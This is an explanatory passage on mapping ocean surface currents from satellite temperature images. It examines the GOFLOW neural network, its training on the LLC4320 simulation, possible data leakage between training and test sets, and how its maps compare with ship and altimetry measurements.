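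### Particle image velocimetry and optical flow

Particle image velocimetry is a laboratory technique closely related to maximum cross-correlation. Experimenters put tiny particles in water, illuminate them with a sheet of laser light and photograph them twice. A program compares windows of equal size from the two photographs and finds the shift that best matches them, using a Fourier transform to test all the shifts efficiently.

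The sea surface has no such particles. Its temperature varies smoothly, and a single front may be as large as the window. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Derivation and Evaluation of Satellite-Based Surface Current*, tested how well the method works under these conditions. They shifted simulated temperature maps of the sea between Korea and Japan, each by a known amount, and had the program calculate the shift. The errors were largest where the motion ran along a front. Where the motion crossed a front at an angle, the calculated vectors were skewed towards the direction perpendicular to the front, as expected from the aperture problem. Using temperature gradients instead of raw temperatures cut the average error, on an index combining speed and direction, from 0.34 to 0.20. Adding faint random speckle to the first image, which gave the program something like particles to follow, reduced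 the error further.

Optical flow, a method from computer vision, gives a velocity for every pixel, whereas matching gives one for each window. Its two main assumptions are that each point keeps its brightness as it moves and that it moves only a small distance between images (Vandal, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields*). If temperature takes the place of brightness, the first assumption is the temperature equation with its right-hand side set to zero. Optical flow therefore has the same ambiguity along fronts, and its classical versions resolve it by assuming that neighbouring pixels move in similar ways.

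Optical flow also benefits from short intervals between images. According to Isern-Fontanet and colleagues, methods that solve the temperature equation cannot resolve anything smaller than the distance the water moves between images. If a current crosses a front at 16 km a day, the limit is 16 km with daily images and 4 km with six-hourly images. With hourly images and a current of 0.5 m/s, it would be 1.8 km, about the size of a pixel. But the temperature changes little in an hour, so sensor noise matters more.

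*Short-Term Variation of the Surface Flow Pattern South of Lombok Strait* (2019) cites a 2008 study that compared both approaches with coastal radar. Solving the temperature equation and maximum cross-correlation were about equally accurate, and maximum cross-correlation gave speeds about 0.9 times the radar's.

### Tests on geostationary images

Space agencies planned such current maps well before GOFLOW. *GOES-R Advanced Baseline Imager (ABI) Algorithm Theoretical Basis Document For Ocean Dynamics* (Maturi, 2010) described an ocean product for the type of imager that GOES-East now carries. NOAA's page *Currents Offshore* illustrated the product with a map made from European satellite data. *GK-2A AMI Algorithm Theoretical Basis Document* (Park, 2019) describes a current product that South Korea prepared for its own weather satellite. Even so, Choi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody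 was yet using operational currents from a geostationary satellite. The published tests suggest some reasons.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Retrievals of Sea Surface Current Vectors from Geostationary Satellite Data (Himawari-8/AHI)*, covered the largest area. They tracked features across the whole region visible to Himawari-8, whose imager is very similar to the one on GOES-East. Compared with drifting buoys, their results had a root-mean-square error of 0.35 m/s in speed and 33° in direction. That speed error would be tolerable in the core of the Gulf Stream, where the current flows at 2 m/s, but it would exceed the average speed of about 0.2 m/s in the simulated western Mediterranean. Some of the difference from the buoys may not be error, since a buoy follows one small parcel of water and feature tracking averages over an area.

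The calculated currents were also 0.11 m/s too fast on average. Kim and colleagues had first considered using brightness temperatures from a single band, but moving clouds and moist air made the sea appear to move faster than it did. They switched to SST to reduce this effect.

Warren and colleagues worked in the strait between Korea and Japan, using a geostationary satellite that records the colour of the sea instead of its temperature. It takes eight images a day, an hour apart, with 500 m pixels. Even with pixels this small, a movement of one pixel in an hour corresponds to a speed of 0.14 m/s, and the team discarded pairs of images less than three hours apart. Their templates were 22 km wide. Over 46 days, the results differed from coastal radar measurements by 0.18 m/s for the eastward component and 0.23 m/s for the northward. The strait's main current averages only 0.12–0.25 m/s, although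 tides can reach 0.4 m/s.

Those errors look better than Kim's, but the test was easier in one respect because Warren and colleagues averaged the radar currents over the same 22 km squares before comparing them. The errors therefore leave out detail lost inside each square. The team mapped an eddy in which the current reversed between 0.3 m/s northward and 0.3 m/s southward over 35 km, but an eddy 10 km across would have fitted inside a single template.

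Clouds were another obstacle. In 2012, satellite images showed more than half of the strait on fewer than 50 days, and more than four-fifths on only nine. In tests with artificial clouds, hiding 15% of each image reduced the number of correct vectors to 80% of the maximum, and hiding 30% reduced it to 30%.

Conditions in the Lombok study suited the method much better. In August 2017, warm water was flowing south through the strait between the Indonesian islands of Bali and Lombok into a cooler Indian Ocean. The current crossed several pixels in an hour, so hourly Himawari-8 images were sufficient. The team interpolated the 2 km pixels to 1 km, which made the smallest velocity step 0.28 m/s, and accepted only correlations of at least 0.85. They measured the warm plume moving south at about 2 m/s. At its leading edge the water moved almost straight across the front, so the ambiguity had little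 effect there.

Inside the strait, the same method often gave slow currents where the water must have been moving fast, because the warm water there had too little contrast to track. Instruments moored in the strait had earlier recorded tidal currents of more than 3 m/s. Nobody had measured the plume farther south, so the 2 m/s figure, though plausible, has not been checked directly.

Choi and colleagues used a neural network only to judge vectors that particle image velocimetry had already produced. The network learned to sort good vectors from bad using the difference between two images, and its training data were simulated temperature maps shifted by known velocities. They tested it on a simulated sea with realistic currents, keeping the 30% of vectors the network rated best. With temperature gradients as input, the correlation with the true current rose from 0.70 to 0.80 for the eastward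 component and from 0.61 to 0.82 for the northward component. For divergence, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.55. They also applied the method to real Himawari-8 images from one day in March 2018, when cloud covered about 68% of the area. The filtered map showed stronger eddies, but the team had no measured currents to compare them with.

Filtering improves a map by leaving most of it blank, and it cannot recover motion that the tracking missed. GOFLOW instead uses a neural network to estimate the currents themselves. Meteorologists had already tried something similar with winds. Vandal and colleagues describe WindFlow, a 2022 network trained on a simulated atmosphere and then applied to GOES-16 images. Its wind speeds were off by about 3 m/s in simulated weather not used in its training, and by less than 5 m/s against weather balloon measurements. It was least accurate in dry air and where features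 were poorly defined, where the older methods also do poorly.

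## Training the network on a simulated ocean

To train GOFLOW's neural network, each example has to pair a series of temperature maps with the right answer, the true current at every pixel. No instrument can measure all those currents. Drifting buoys come closest. Yu, Ponte and colleagues (2019), in *Surface Kinetic Energy Distributions in the Global Oceans*, used records from 15,329 of them from 1987 to 2018. They kept only buoys that still had their drogue, an underwater sail that helps a buoy move with the water and limits how far the wind can push it. That left 61 million hourly records of currents worldwide.

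Yaradoddi and colleagues trained their network on a simulated area of ocean measuring 256 by 384 km. Its 24,576 grid points supply about 250 million current values over 10,196 hours. Unlike a measurement from a lone buoy, each value has neighbours on all sides, which are needed to calculate vorticity and divergence.

Buoys have other drawbacks as training data. A drogue follows the water about 15 m down, whereas the satellite images show the surface. Yu and colleagues put the typical error in the buoys' velocities at about 5 cm/s. Buoys also tend to collect where surface water converges. Yaradoddi and colleagues nevertheless describe a 2025 network trained on buoy data to estimate currents from SWOT's sea heights. But GOFLOW is meant to map small, short-lived features over a wide area, which requires training on complete maps of the currents. Its developers took these maps from a simulation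 called LLC4320, so the network may also have learned the simulation's mistakes.

### The LLC4320 simulation

LLC stands for latitude–longitude–polar cap, the layout of the simulation's grid. The grid has 13 square tiles with 4,320 points per side and 90 levels from the surface to the seabed, for a total of about 22 billion cells. Dimitris Menemenlis completed the run in 2015 with help from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and NASA's Ames Research Center. More than 200 scientific publications have used the simulation, according to *The accuracy of barotropic and baroclinic tides* (Ansong, Arbic and colleagues, 2026).

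The simulation's grid spacing is 1/48 of a degree, or about 1.8 km from east to west at the latitude of the Gulf Stream. The simulation advances in 25-second steps and saves a snapshot every hour. It covers 14 months, from 13 September 2011 to 15 November 2012. A European weather model supplies the wind, sunlight and air temperature every six hours, on a grid of about 16 km. The simulation also includes the 16 main components of the tide.

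Once the simulation starts, it isn't corrected with measurements of the real ocean. Its eddies and fronts are realistic, but on any given date they are not where the real ones were. A real satellite image from a day in March 2012 therefore can't be paired with the simulated currents for that day. The temperatures and currents used for training both have to come from the simulation, and GOFLOW worked with real images only afterwards.

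LLC4320 has a 2 km grid, but an ocean model needs several grid points to represent an eddy, and Yu and colleagues cite an effective resolution of about 8 km. The simulation therefore covers much of the submesoscale but contains few realistic examples at the smallest scales, where sharp fronts are narrowest.

### How well it matches the real ocean

In *An evaluation of the LLC4320 global-ocean simulation*, Gallmeier, Prochaska and colleagues (2023) report the largest test of the simulation's temperature patterns. They cut 2.85 million nearly cloud-free squares, each 144 km across, from images that a polar-orbiting satellite took between 2012 and 2020. They matched each with a simulated square from the same place and time of year.

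The team trained a neural network on the satellite squares to score how common each pattern was, because eddies are in different places in the simulated and real images and a pixel-by-pixel comparison would have been pointless. Squares with little contrast scored higher than busy ones with strong fronts. The team then compared the median scores of the simulated and real squares in cells about 100 km wide. In 65% of the ocean, the difference between the two medians was within the ordinary variation between two four-year periods of satellite images.

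The simulated Gulf Stream is one of the exceptions. It leaves the American coast too early, and at 70°W it runs about 250 km south of its real average position, roughly 100 km beyond the southern limit of the paths observed by satellite. It also fades out near 62°W for no obvious reason.

The simulated Gulf Stream's wrong position matters because GOFLOW's published test data come from that region. It does not necessarily harm the training, however. *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* lists only temperature maps as input, so the network does not receive the latitude and longitude. Gallmeier and colleagues also found that patterns in the misplaced stream looked much like satellite images of the real one. The mix of examples is a bigger concern, because a training area with fixed boundaries would have fast current and quiet water in different places from the real sea. *Codebase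 for training GOFLOW* describes the training data only as a small regional piece of LLC4320, which is not enough to tell how much this affected GOFLOW.

Gallmeier's test compared only single images, but GOFLOW depends on how a pattern changes from one hour to the next. A simulation could produce realistic fronts and still move them at the wrong speed.

Yu and colleagues tested the simulation's current speeds by comparing its kinetic energy with estimates from buoys. Currents that vary over more than two days hold over 80% of the energy. For these, the simulation and the buoys agreed to within a factor of 1.5, except near the equator, where the simulation had half as much energy.

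The simulation was less accurate for faster changes. After a gust of wind, surface water keeps moving and the Coriolis effect turns it in a circle, which takes about 19 hours at 38°N. The simulation had only a third of the observed energy in these motions, probably because its winds change only every six hours. It had four times the observed energy in currents that follow the twice-daily tide. Energy is proportional to the square of speed, so those simulated currents were about twice as fast as the real ones.

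Yu and colleagues mentioned a possible mistake in the tidal forcing, and Ansong and colleagues have now documented one. A misunderstanding among the people who set up the run made the pull of the moon and sun too strong by a factor of 1.1121. The run also left out a correction for the tide's own gravity and for the way its weight bends the seabed. If tidal currents grow in proportion to the pull, this would raise their energy by only 24%, so most of the excess energy must have other causes. One likely cause is that the simulation has no drag term for the energy tides lose over rough seabed. The modellers are now repeating the run with better tides, but GOFLOW's code and trained network date from 2025, so they must be based on the old run.

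The main tide probably does little harm to GOFLOW. It moves a whole region of water in the same direction, so a network can learn how far the pattern moves at a given speed even if such speeds occur too often in the simulation. Internal tides, which are internal waves with a tidal rhythm, cause more trouble because they alternately squeeze and spread the water near the surface. In the area that Yaradoddi and colleagues studied, motions with periods under 13 hours, mostly such waves, produced 63% of the variation in divergence at a depth of 53 m. A network trained on internal tides that are too strong may predict too much divergence.

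### What the network does with three images

GOFLOW is a U-Net, a type of network that compresses an image and then expands it, with direct links that carry fine detail from the first stage to the second. The descriptions in its two data and code records do not give the number or size of its layers. As an example of the design, the U-Net that Yaradoddi and colleagues built uses patches of 64 × 64 pixels, each covering 128 × 128 km.

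1. **Find local patterns.** The network slides a 3 × 3 grid of weights across the input maps. At each position it multiplies the values by the weights and adds up the results. One set of weights may respond to a north–south front, another to a patch that is getting warmer.

2. **Compress.** From each block of 2 × 2 pixels, the network keeps only the largest value, which halves the width of the map. After four rounds of this, with more pattern-finding in between, the patch has shrunk to 4 × 4 cells, each covering 32 km of sea.

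3. **Expand.** Four further stages enlarge the maps to 64 × 64 pixels again. At each stage, a direct link brings in the map of the same size from the compressing half, which restores the exact positions of fronts.

4. **Give the current.** The last layer turns the result into two maps, one of the eastward speed and one of the northward speed.

The compressed stages help with the ambiguity along fronts, because a wider view may include a bend or an eddy that reveals the missing motion. The network can also use regularities in the simulation. In the northern hemisphere, for example, a current along a front usually has the warm water on its right, as the Gulf Stream does. A single still image can therefore suggest the direction of flow along the front, which the older tracking methods could not determine. But relying on this rule will cause errors wherever the real sea departs from it, for instance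 where differences in salt cancel the effect of temperature on density.

Three hourly images are better than two. The change from the first to the third, divided by two hours, is a good estimate of the rate of change at the middle hour, which is the hour GOFLOW maps. The second image shows where the fronts are at that time. Doubling the interval also doubles the signal. For a current of 0.5 m/s across a gradient of 0.1 K per km, the signal rises from 1.3 to about 2.5 times the noise in the difference between two single images.

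The network appears to be small. A single 4.4 MB file makes up nearly all of the 4.5 MB *Codebase for training GOFLOW*. If that file holds the trained weights at the usual four bytes each, GOFLOW has about 1.1 million weights. The final network of Yaradoddi and colleagues has 120 million. A small network runs quickly and is less able to memorize its training data, but it may miss subtler patterns.

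### Why a blurred map can score well

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the predicted maps are from the simulated truth. GOFLOW's loss has two parts. *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* calls them a "local point velocity loss" and a "log spectral loss", without giving formulas. A common form of the first is the mean squared error,

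L_point = (1/N) Σ [(û − u)² + (v̂ − v)²]

where û and v̂ are the predicted speeds, *u* and *v* the true ones, and the sum runs over all *N* pixels.

This loss favours blurred maps when used alone. Suppose the images show a small eddy but leave its position unclear, so that the current at one pixel is equally likely to be 0.2 m/s northward or 0.2 m/s southward. If the network predicts 0.2 m/s northward, it is right half the time and wrong by 0.4 m/s the other half, so its average squared error is 0.08. If it predicts no current, it is always wrong by 0.2 m/s, and the average is 0.04. Training will therefore push the prediction towards zero, and the eddy will disappear from the map.

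Small features also carry little energy, so losing them costs little. The spectral loss corrects for this. A Fourier transform splits a map into waves of different lengths, and the power spectrum *E(k)* gives the energy at each wavenumber *k*, which is higher for shorter waves. One natural form of the loss is

L_spec = (1/K) Σ [ln Ê(k) − ln E(k)]²

where Ê is the spectrum of the predicted map and *K* the number of wavenumbers.

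An invented example shows the effect of the logarithm. A large feature has a power of 100, and the network's estimate is off by 1%. A small feature has a power of 1, and the network's estimate is only 0.5.

| Feature | True power | Predicted power | Squared error | Squared error of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 100 | 99 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| Small | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

The large feature counts four times as much as the small one under the plain penalty, even though the network predicts the large one almost perfectly. Under the logarithmic penalty, the small feature counts about 4,800 times as much as the large one, because the difference between two logarithms depends only on the ratio of the two numbers.

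"Spectral bias" may be another reason to give small features extra weight. Gray (2025) describes it as a bias in all deep neural networks that makes it hard for them to capture the small-scale features of turbulent flows. Researchers identified it as the cause of instability in AI weather models.

The spectral loss cannot replace the pointwise loss, because a power spectrum contains no information about position. An eddy of the right size and strength would incur no spectral penalty even if it were in the wrong place. The two losses can also conflict. In the example of the uncertain eddy, a prediction of zero has no power and incurs a huge logarithmic penalty, so the combined loss pushes the network to predict one direction. The map then looks more realistic, but its average squared error at that pixel is twice that of predicting zero. The strength of this effect in GOFLOW depends on the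 relative weight of the two losses, which the record's description does not give. A realistic spectrum is weak evidence that the small features are in the right places, because the network was trained to produce one.

### How training choices affect a similar network

Yaradoddi and colleagues published a study in November 2026 of how to train a U-Net on LLC4320. Unlike GOFLOW's, their network estimates currents from sea surface height, with SST and wind as additional inputs, and uses maps from a single hour. But both networks are U-Nets trained on the same simulation, so the study gives an idea of how much training choices matter.

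The team started with a standard U-Net and changed it one step at a time. The table gives the results for currents at a depth of 53 m, in a period excluded from training. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Version | Typical error in speed | Correlation for vorticity | Correlation for divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geostrophic formula, no network | 0.069 m/s | 0.75 | 0 |
| Standard U-Net | 0.068 m/s | 0.76 | 0.11 |
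| + rotated and shifted patches | 0.056 m/s | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| + predicting only the departure from geostrophy | 0.056 m/s | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| + penalties for vorticity and divergence errors | 0.052 m/s | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| + a wider network | 0.050 m/s | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| + longer training | 0.049 m/s | 0.93 | 0.66 |

The standard U-Net was hardly better than a formula that needs no training. Its error on new data stopped falling after at most five passes through the training set, while its error on the training set kept falling, a sign that it was memorizing the examples.

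Rotating the patches and cutting them out at random positions gave the network more varied examples and reduced the error by 17%. Rotation is valid because, over a small area, the same equations of motion apply to currents in any direction. The team did not use mirror images, which would have reversed the Coriolis effect. Rotation could also help GOFLOW by preventing a bias toward predicting that strong currents run northeast. The descriptions in GOFLOW's records do not indicate whether its developers used rotation.

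The penalties are the closest counterpart to GOFLOW's spectral loss. Both give more weight to small features, but the penalties compare vorticity and divergence point by point, so a misplaced eddy still counts as an error. They produced the largest single improvement in the divergence estimates. Removing them from the final version raised the error in speed from 0.049 to 0.053 m/s and lowered the correlation for divergence from 0.66 to 0.55. Giving small features more weight can therefore improve the estimated currents, at least when the loss takes position into account.

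Even the final network smoothed the sharpest fronts. Strain exceeded half of *f* at 3.7% of points in its maps, compared with 5.8% in the simulation. The standard U-Net was much worse, with visibly over-smooth currents. In its maps, the peak flow of energy from larger to smaller currents was about a quarter of the true value, compared with 80% for the final network.

The team also trained the network to estimate currents at the surface, with an error of 0.051 m/s. The error rose to 0.080 m/s without wind data but was 0.049 m/s without SST, so temperature did not make the speeds more accurate. This network received maps from a single hour, so it could not follow the movement of temperature patterns, which is GOFLOW's main source of information. GOFLOW relies entirely on temperature and has no wind data, but currents driven by the wind carry warm and cold water along like any others, so three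 images in a row can reveal them.

The study also found that the benefit of adding SST depended on the season. At 53 m, SST reduced the error in every comparison for July and August. From late August to November, it sometimes made no difference and sometimes increased the error. A test on a single season can therefore be misleading, and LLC4320 covers only 14 months, which leaves few chances to test the same season twice.

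### Test data that are too close to the training data

Researchers usually measure a network's error on a held-out test set, which is data kept out of training and used only at the end. If they choose the test set at random from an hourly simulation, most test maps will be nearly identical to training maps from neighbouring hours.

Yaradoddi and colleagues measured how much difference this makes. With a random split, 96% of the patches used for evaluation had a training patch from the same place one hour earlier or later. The currents typically changed by only 0.024 m/s in that hour. Averaging the neighbouring training maps, with no network, gave an error of 0.013 m/s, slightly lower than the 0.014 m/s from one version of the network. The networks' errors roughly doubled when the nearest training patch was two hours away instead of one, while the error of the geostrophic formula did not.

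The team then divided the record into consecutive blocks. They trained the network on September 2011 to early July 2012, used the next block to choose the best version, and ran the final test on late August to mid-November 2012. The configuration that had scored 0.014 m/s with the random split now had an error of 0.065 m/s, close to that of the geostrophic formula, so the random split had understated its error by a factor of about five.

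Overlap would be an even greater risk for a network that uses three images at a time. An example centred on noon uses the maps from 11:00, 12:00 and 13:00, and the next one, centred on 13:00, shares two of them. *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* does not describe how test hours were separated from training hours. This is not evidence of a leak, but it makes a good test score harder to interpret. The score is informative if the test maps come from one unbroken stretch of time, well separated from the training data, but it could be several times too good if they are scattered hours from the same months.

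When the data are split by time, the training and test sets still come from the same simulation, LLC4320. If the simulated tides are too strong, they are too strong in both sets, so reproducing that error does not lower the network's test score.

### From simulated images to real ones

The simulated temperature maps have no gaps or sensor noise. They also give the temperature of a layer 1 m thick, whereas the satellite measures only the surface skin. The two GOFLOW records contain no information on whether the developers added artificial noise or gaps during training, which would have prepared the network for some of these differences.

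The simplest mismatch between the simulation and the satellite images is pixel size. A network of this kind learns to convert a shift in pixels into a speed. On a 1.8 km grid, a shift of one pixel an hour corresponds to 0.5 m/s. GOES-East pixels off the American coast are about 2.9 km from north to south, so the same shift in that direction corresponds to 0.8 m/s. Unless the images are first resampled to the training grid, the network will underestimate the speed of every northward and southward current. This error would be easy to spot because it would be roughly the same percentage everywhere.

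Noise would do the most damage in quiet water with little contrast, where the network might mistake random speckle for small currents. Gallmeier and colleagues had a related difficulty when they added random noise of 0.04 K to the simulated squares to make them comparable with satellite images. They later concluded that this was probably too little noise for the quietest regions.

Comparing GOFLOW maps from different hours should help reveal noise. Maps three hours apart share no input images, so their random errors should be largely independent. In the simulated ocean southwest of Africa, the current speed at a depth of 53 m changed by 0.044 m/s in two hours and 0.087 m/s in six. Surface currents can change faster, but if a GOFLOW map of a quiet region changes by several times as much in three hours, the change is probably noise.

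Cloud is harder to deal with because networks like these generally need complete images, so someone has to fill in the missing pixels, and the edge of a filled area can look like a front. Cloud masks also miss some cloud. Gallmeier and colleagues accepted only squares in which the mask had removed less than 2% of the pixels, but when they inspected 194 of these from one small area, they still found significant cloud contamination in half of them. A network trained on clear simulated skies has no examples of cloud to learn from. Its errors would probably appear as strong currents along the edges of masked areas, or as eddies that drift with the wind.

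The shifting edges of sun-warmed patches on calm days could cause errors in a similar way. LLC4320 contains few good examples of these edges because its weather changes only every six hours and has no detail finer than about 16 km. If GOFLOW's currents were regularly stronger on calm, sunny afternoons than on the nights before and after, these edges would be the first cause to suspect.

Faults that the network has learned from the simulation would be harder to notice, because the maps would look natural. Tidal currents might be too strong, for example, or the smallest eddies too weak. Real images will correct many of these faults if GOFLOW mostly follows the movement of the patterns, but not if it mostly recognizes the shape of a front and supplies the current that usually goes with it in LLC4320.

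Because the trained network is public, anyone can test whether it relies on the movement of patterns or on their shapes by feeding it the same three images in reverse order. It should return the opposite current if it relies on movement, and much the same current as before if it relies on shapes. GOFLOW probably combines the two, and the result could differ between sharp fronts and quiet water. The test would show where the maps depend most on the simulation, and so where measurements from ships would be most useful.

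## Checking the current maps against ships and altimeters

GOFLOW's developers compared its currents with simulated currents withheld from training, with currents that ships measured in the Gulf Stream region in 2023, and with standard altimetry maps. The University of Rhode Island reports that GOFLOW "matched existing measurement techniques while revealing much finer detail", but gives no error figures. Nor do Tel Aviv University's release, the descriptions of the data and code records, or the abstract for Pizzo's 2026 talk *Upper Ocean Currents*. Readers can't tell from these sources whether a GOFLOW current of 0.3 m/s is accurate to within 0.05 m/s or 0.25 m/s.

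### Simulated currents

The developers knew the true current at every pixel only in the simulation. *GOFLOW predictions on LLC4320 held-out test set* contains the network's predictions and the simulated currents, so anyone can download the data and calculate the errors, including those in vorticity and divergence.

To show what a good score would be, the table gives the surface results for Yaradoddi and colleagues' network, which works mainly from sea surface height.

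| Estimate | Typical error in speed | Average error in direction | Correlation for vorticity | Correlation for divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geostrophic formula | 0.125 m/s | 35° | 0.76 | 0 |
| Network without wind data | 0.080 m/s | 21° | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Network with wind data | 0.051 m/s | 12° | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The geostrophic formula used perfect sea heights, which no satellite provides every hour, so GOFLOW could be useful even if its errors were as large as those in the first row. The correlations don't show whether the predicted currents have the right strength. A network that put every eddy in the right place but made its currents half as fast as they really were would still have a correlation of 1.

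Even a good score would apply only to the simulation, and it could overstate GOFLOW's accuracy if the test hours were close to the training hours. It could also understate GOFLOW's usefulness for some purposes. According to Pizzo, the method "inherently filters internal waves", but the simulated currents contain those waves, so every wave GOFLOW leaves out counts as an error, mainly in divergence. Someone mapping fronts and eddies may want the waves removed.

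The claim is plausible for short waves but less so for internal tides. If a wave pushes surface water back and forth at up to 0.1 m/s every 30 minutes, the water moves less than 60 m each way, far too little to see with 2 km pixels. Yaradoddi and colleagues also cite a 2023 study in which networks working from sea surface height filtered out the divergence caused by waves. But an internal tide with the same top speed and a period of 12.4 hours carries the water about 1.4 km in one direction before it turns back. In three images spanning two hours, this looks much like a steady current, so GOFLOW probably keeps a good part of it.

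### Currents measured from ships

The comparison with ships is the most valuable of the three, because an ADCP doesn't depend on sea temperature or a simulation. It sends pulses of sound down in several slanting beams. Small drifting particles and animals scatter some of the sound back, and the change in its pitch shows how fast they are moving along each beam. The delay before each echo gives the depth.

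The universities' releases do not give the number of ships or crossings, or the weather at the time. The "much finer detail" must mean finer than altimetry, since ships record fine detail along their tracks. GO-SHIP, an international programme of ocean surveys from research ships, recommends averaging ADCP measurements over a few minutes. At 6 m/s a ship covers 1.8 km in five minutes, less than the width of a GOES-East pixel in this region.

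Agreement is also easier to achieve in the Gulf Stream than in most places. Suppose the current along a ship's track has a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s, because the ship crosses from quiet water into the stream and out again. If the map has random errors of 0.2 m/s, its correlation with the true current is

0.6 / √(0.6² + 0.2²) = 0.95

In quiet water, where the current varies by only 0.1 m/s, the same errors would give a correlation of 0.45. So a high correlation across the whole stream is good evidence that GOFLOW captures the stream, but weak evidence that it captures the small eddies beside it.

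A single ship cannot fully test vorticity or divergence either. On an eastward course it records how *u* and *v* change from west to east, but vorticity and divergence also depend on how they change from south to north. The current changes little along a long, straight front, so a ship that crosses one at a right angle can measure most of the vorticity and divergence there. For a full test, researchers need several ships side by side or a group of drifting buoys.

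### Why a ship and a perfect map would still disagree

Farrar and Zippel point out in *Challenges in measuring the vertical structure of near-surface currents* that comparing currents measured at different depths or with different techniques can be even harder than measuring them. Even error-free GOFLOW maps would differ from an ADCP record in several ways.

Depth is probably the most important difference. GOFLOW estimates the current at the surface, where the wind has more effect, while a ship's ADCP measures it deeper down. The ADCP sits in the hull and cannot use echoes from the water just below it. GO-SHIP warns that the shallowest measurement is often biased if operators make this blank zone too thin. With an instrument 5 m down, a blank zone of 8 m and measurements averaged over 8 m layers, the first layer is centred 17 m below the surface.

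The difference can be large. The Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative's *Study Finds Currents One Centimeter Below Ocean’s Surface Greatly Affect Material Transport* (2018) reports measurements from the northern Gulf of Mexico in which the current 1 cm down was twice as fast as the average for the top metre and nearly four times as fast as the average for the top 10 m. The top metre was therefore moving nearly twice as fast as the top 10 m. The difference should be proportionally much smaller in the core of the Gulf Stream, where the strong current reaches far below the ship's hull.

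The two methods also average differently. A five-minute ADCP average covers a thin line through the water and includes short internal waves, while GOFLOW gives a value for a whole pixel based on two hours of images. GOFLOW's maps are an hour apart, and a ship moving at 6 m/s travels about 22 km in that time. Comparing a full day of ship measurements with a single map will therefore count real changes in the current as errors.

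Errors in the ship's position matter less, because GPS locates a ship to within much less than a pixel. But if the satellite image is misaligned by 2 km, a sharp front on the map will be 2 km from where the ship crossed it. Between those two positions, the map could be wrong by 1 m/s or more, even if it has the right current on both sides of the front.

The ADCP has errors of its own, mostly because it measures the water's motion relative to a moving ship. To find the current, a program has to add the ship's velocity, which is usually much larger. At 6 m/s, an error of 0.5° in the ship's heading creates a false sideways current of

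6 × sin(0.5°) = 0.05 m/s

A mechanical gyrocompass can be off by about a degree, which causes an error of 0.10 m/s in the measured current. Most currents in the open ocean are slower than 0.20 m/s, according to the University of Hawaii, so ships need a satellite-based compass to correct the heading. GO-SHIP calls for headings accurate to about 0.1°, which would reduce the error to 0.01 m/s. A heading error can last for hours, and averaging along a straight course does not remove it, but it largely cancels when researchers subtract neighbouring measurements to estimate vorticity.

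In bad weather, bubbles under the ship's hull can bias ADCP data or make them unusable, and clouds hide the sea from the satellite. Most good matches therefore come from fair weather, so they provide little evidence of how well GOFLOW works in the clear gaps between storms.

### How much of the difference is the map's fault

An invented example shows how to separate these errors. Suppose GOFLOW and a ship differ by 0.20 m/s (root mean square). The instrument accounts for 0.05 m/s, and the mismatch in depth, averaging and position for 0.10 m/s. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

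total² = instrument² + mismatch² + map²

map = √(0.20² − 0.05² − 0.10²) = √0.0275 ≈ 0.17 m/s

Most of the difference therefore comes from the map, even though the instrument and the mismatch seem to explain three-quarters of it when simply added together.

The map's calculated error depends heavily on the estimated mismatch. It would be 0.12 m/s if the mismatch were 0.15 m/s instead of 0.10, and 0.19 m/s if the mismatch were zero. Overestimating the mismatch therefore makes a map look more accurate than it is. The formula also assumes that the errors are unrelated, which may not be true. For example, a strong wind increases the difference between the surface and the water at 17 m, and may also make GOFLOW less accurate.

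Researchers could use the LLC4320 simulation to estimate the mismatch. Because it has currents at 90 levels, they could send an imaginary ship through it, record the current 17 m down in five-minute steps (interpolating between the hourly snapshots), and compare the result with the surface current on the hourly maps. Neither would contain instrument or GOFLOW errors, so the whole difference would be mismatch. The estimate would probably be a little low in windy conditions, since the simulation's wind-driven circular currents have too little energy.

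### An hourly map beside a ten-day map

The University of Rhode Island's release includes a GOFLOW map of current speeds and vorticity next to a map of the same region from AVISO, a French service that distributes altimetry data. The GOFLOW map uses hourly data and has far more small features than the AVISO map, which is built from a 10-day average.

The large features are the right place to check whether GOFLOW and altimetry agree. Altimetry uses neither temperature nor LLC4320, so if both maps show the Gulf Stream flowing at similar speeds, GOFLOW is unlikely to have a serious error in its scale or direction. The stream's position is a weaker test, because its warm edge is already visible in the temperature images the network takes as input.

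For a fair comparison, researchers would average all 240 hourly GOFLOW maps from the same 10 days, then smooth the result to about 150 km, roughly the size of the smallest feature the merged altimetry can resolve. Clouds complicate this because each pixel's average would include only the clear hours.

Some differences would remain even then, and not all of them would come from errors in GOFLOW. AVISO puts the error in sea surface height along a satellite's track at about 3 cm in the deep ocean. If the errors at two points 100 km apart differ by that much, the geostrophic current calculated from them at 38°N is wrong by 0.03 m/s. The geostrophic formula also leaves out currents driven directly by the wind. Maps of the full current also need an estimate of the sea's average height. Chassignet and Xu, in *Impact of wind stress formulation on Gulf Stream pathway and variability*, found that a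 recent estimate makes the stream's top speed about 10% too low. GOFLOW could therefore be right even if its stream were 10% faster than the altimetry's.

The extra detail is much harder to judge. The merged altimetry misses many real eddies because they are too small, such as the one SWOT detected off South Africa, so their absence from the AVISO map is not evidence against GOFLOW. But adding random swirls to the AVISO map would also give it more detail, and smoothing would remove them and leave perfect agreement at large scales, so comparing the smoothed maps cannot distinguish random swirls from real eddies.

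The right amount of detail is also not enough, because a map's small features can have about the right strength but the wrong structure. In the simulated surface currents of Yaradoddi and colleagues, the geostrophic map's kinetic energy was within 15% of the true value at wavelengths of 10–20 km, but its peak flow of energy from larger to smaller currents was only 14% of the true value.

Pizzo describes another encouraging result, that GOFLOW's maps of the Gulf Stream have asymmetries in vorticity and divergence that researchers had previously documented only in detailed ocean models. However, GOFLOW learned from such a model, which weakens this evidence. In the test by Yaradoddi and colleagues, the network reproduced and slightly exaggerated the simulation's asymmetry in vorticity, with a skewness of 0.42 instead of 0.35. The real Gulf Stream may well have the same asymmetries, but GOFLOW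 could also have carried them over from its training.

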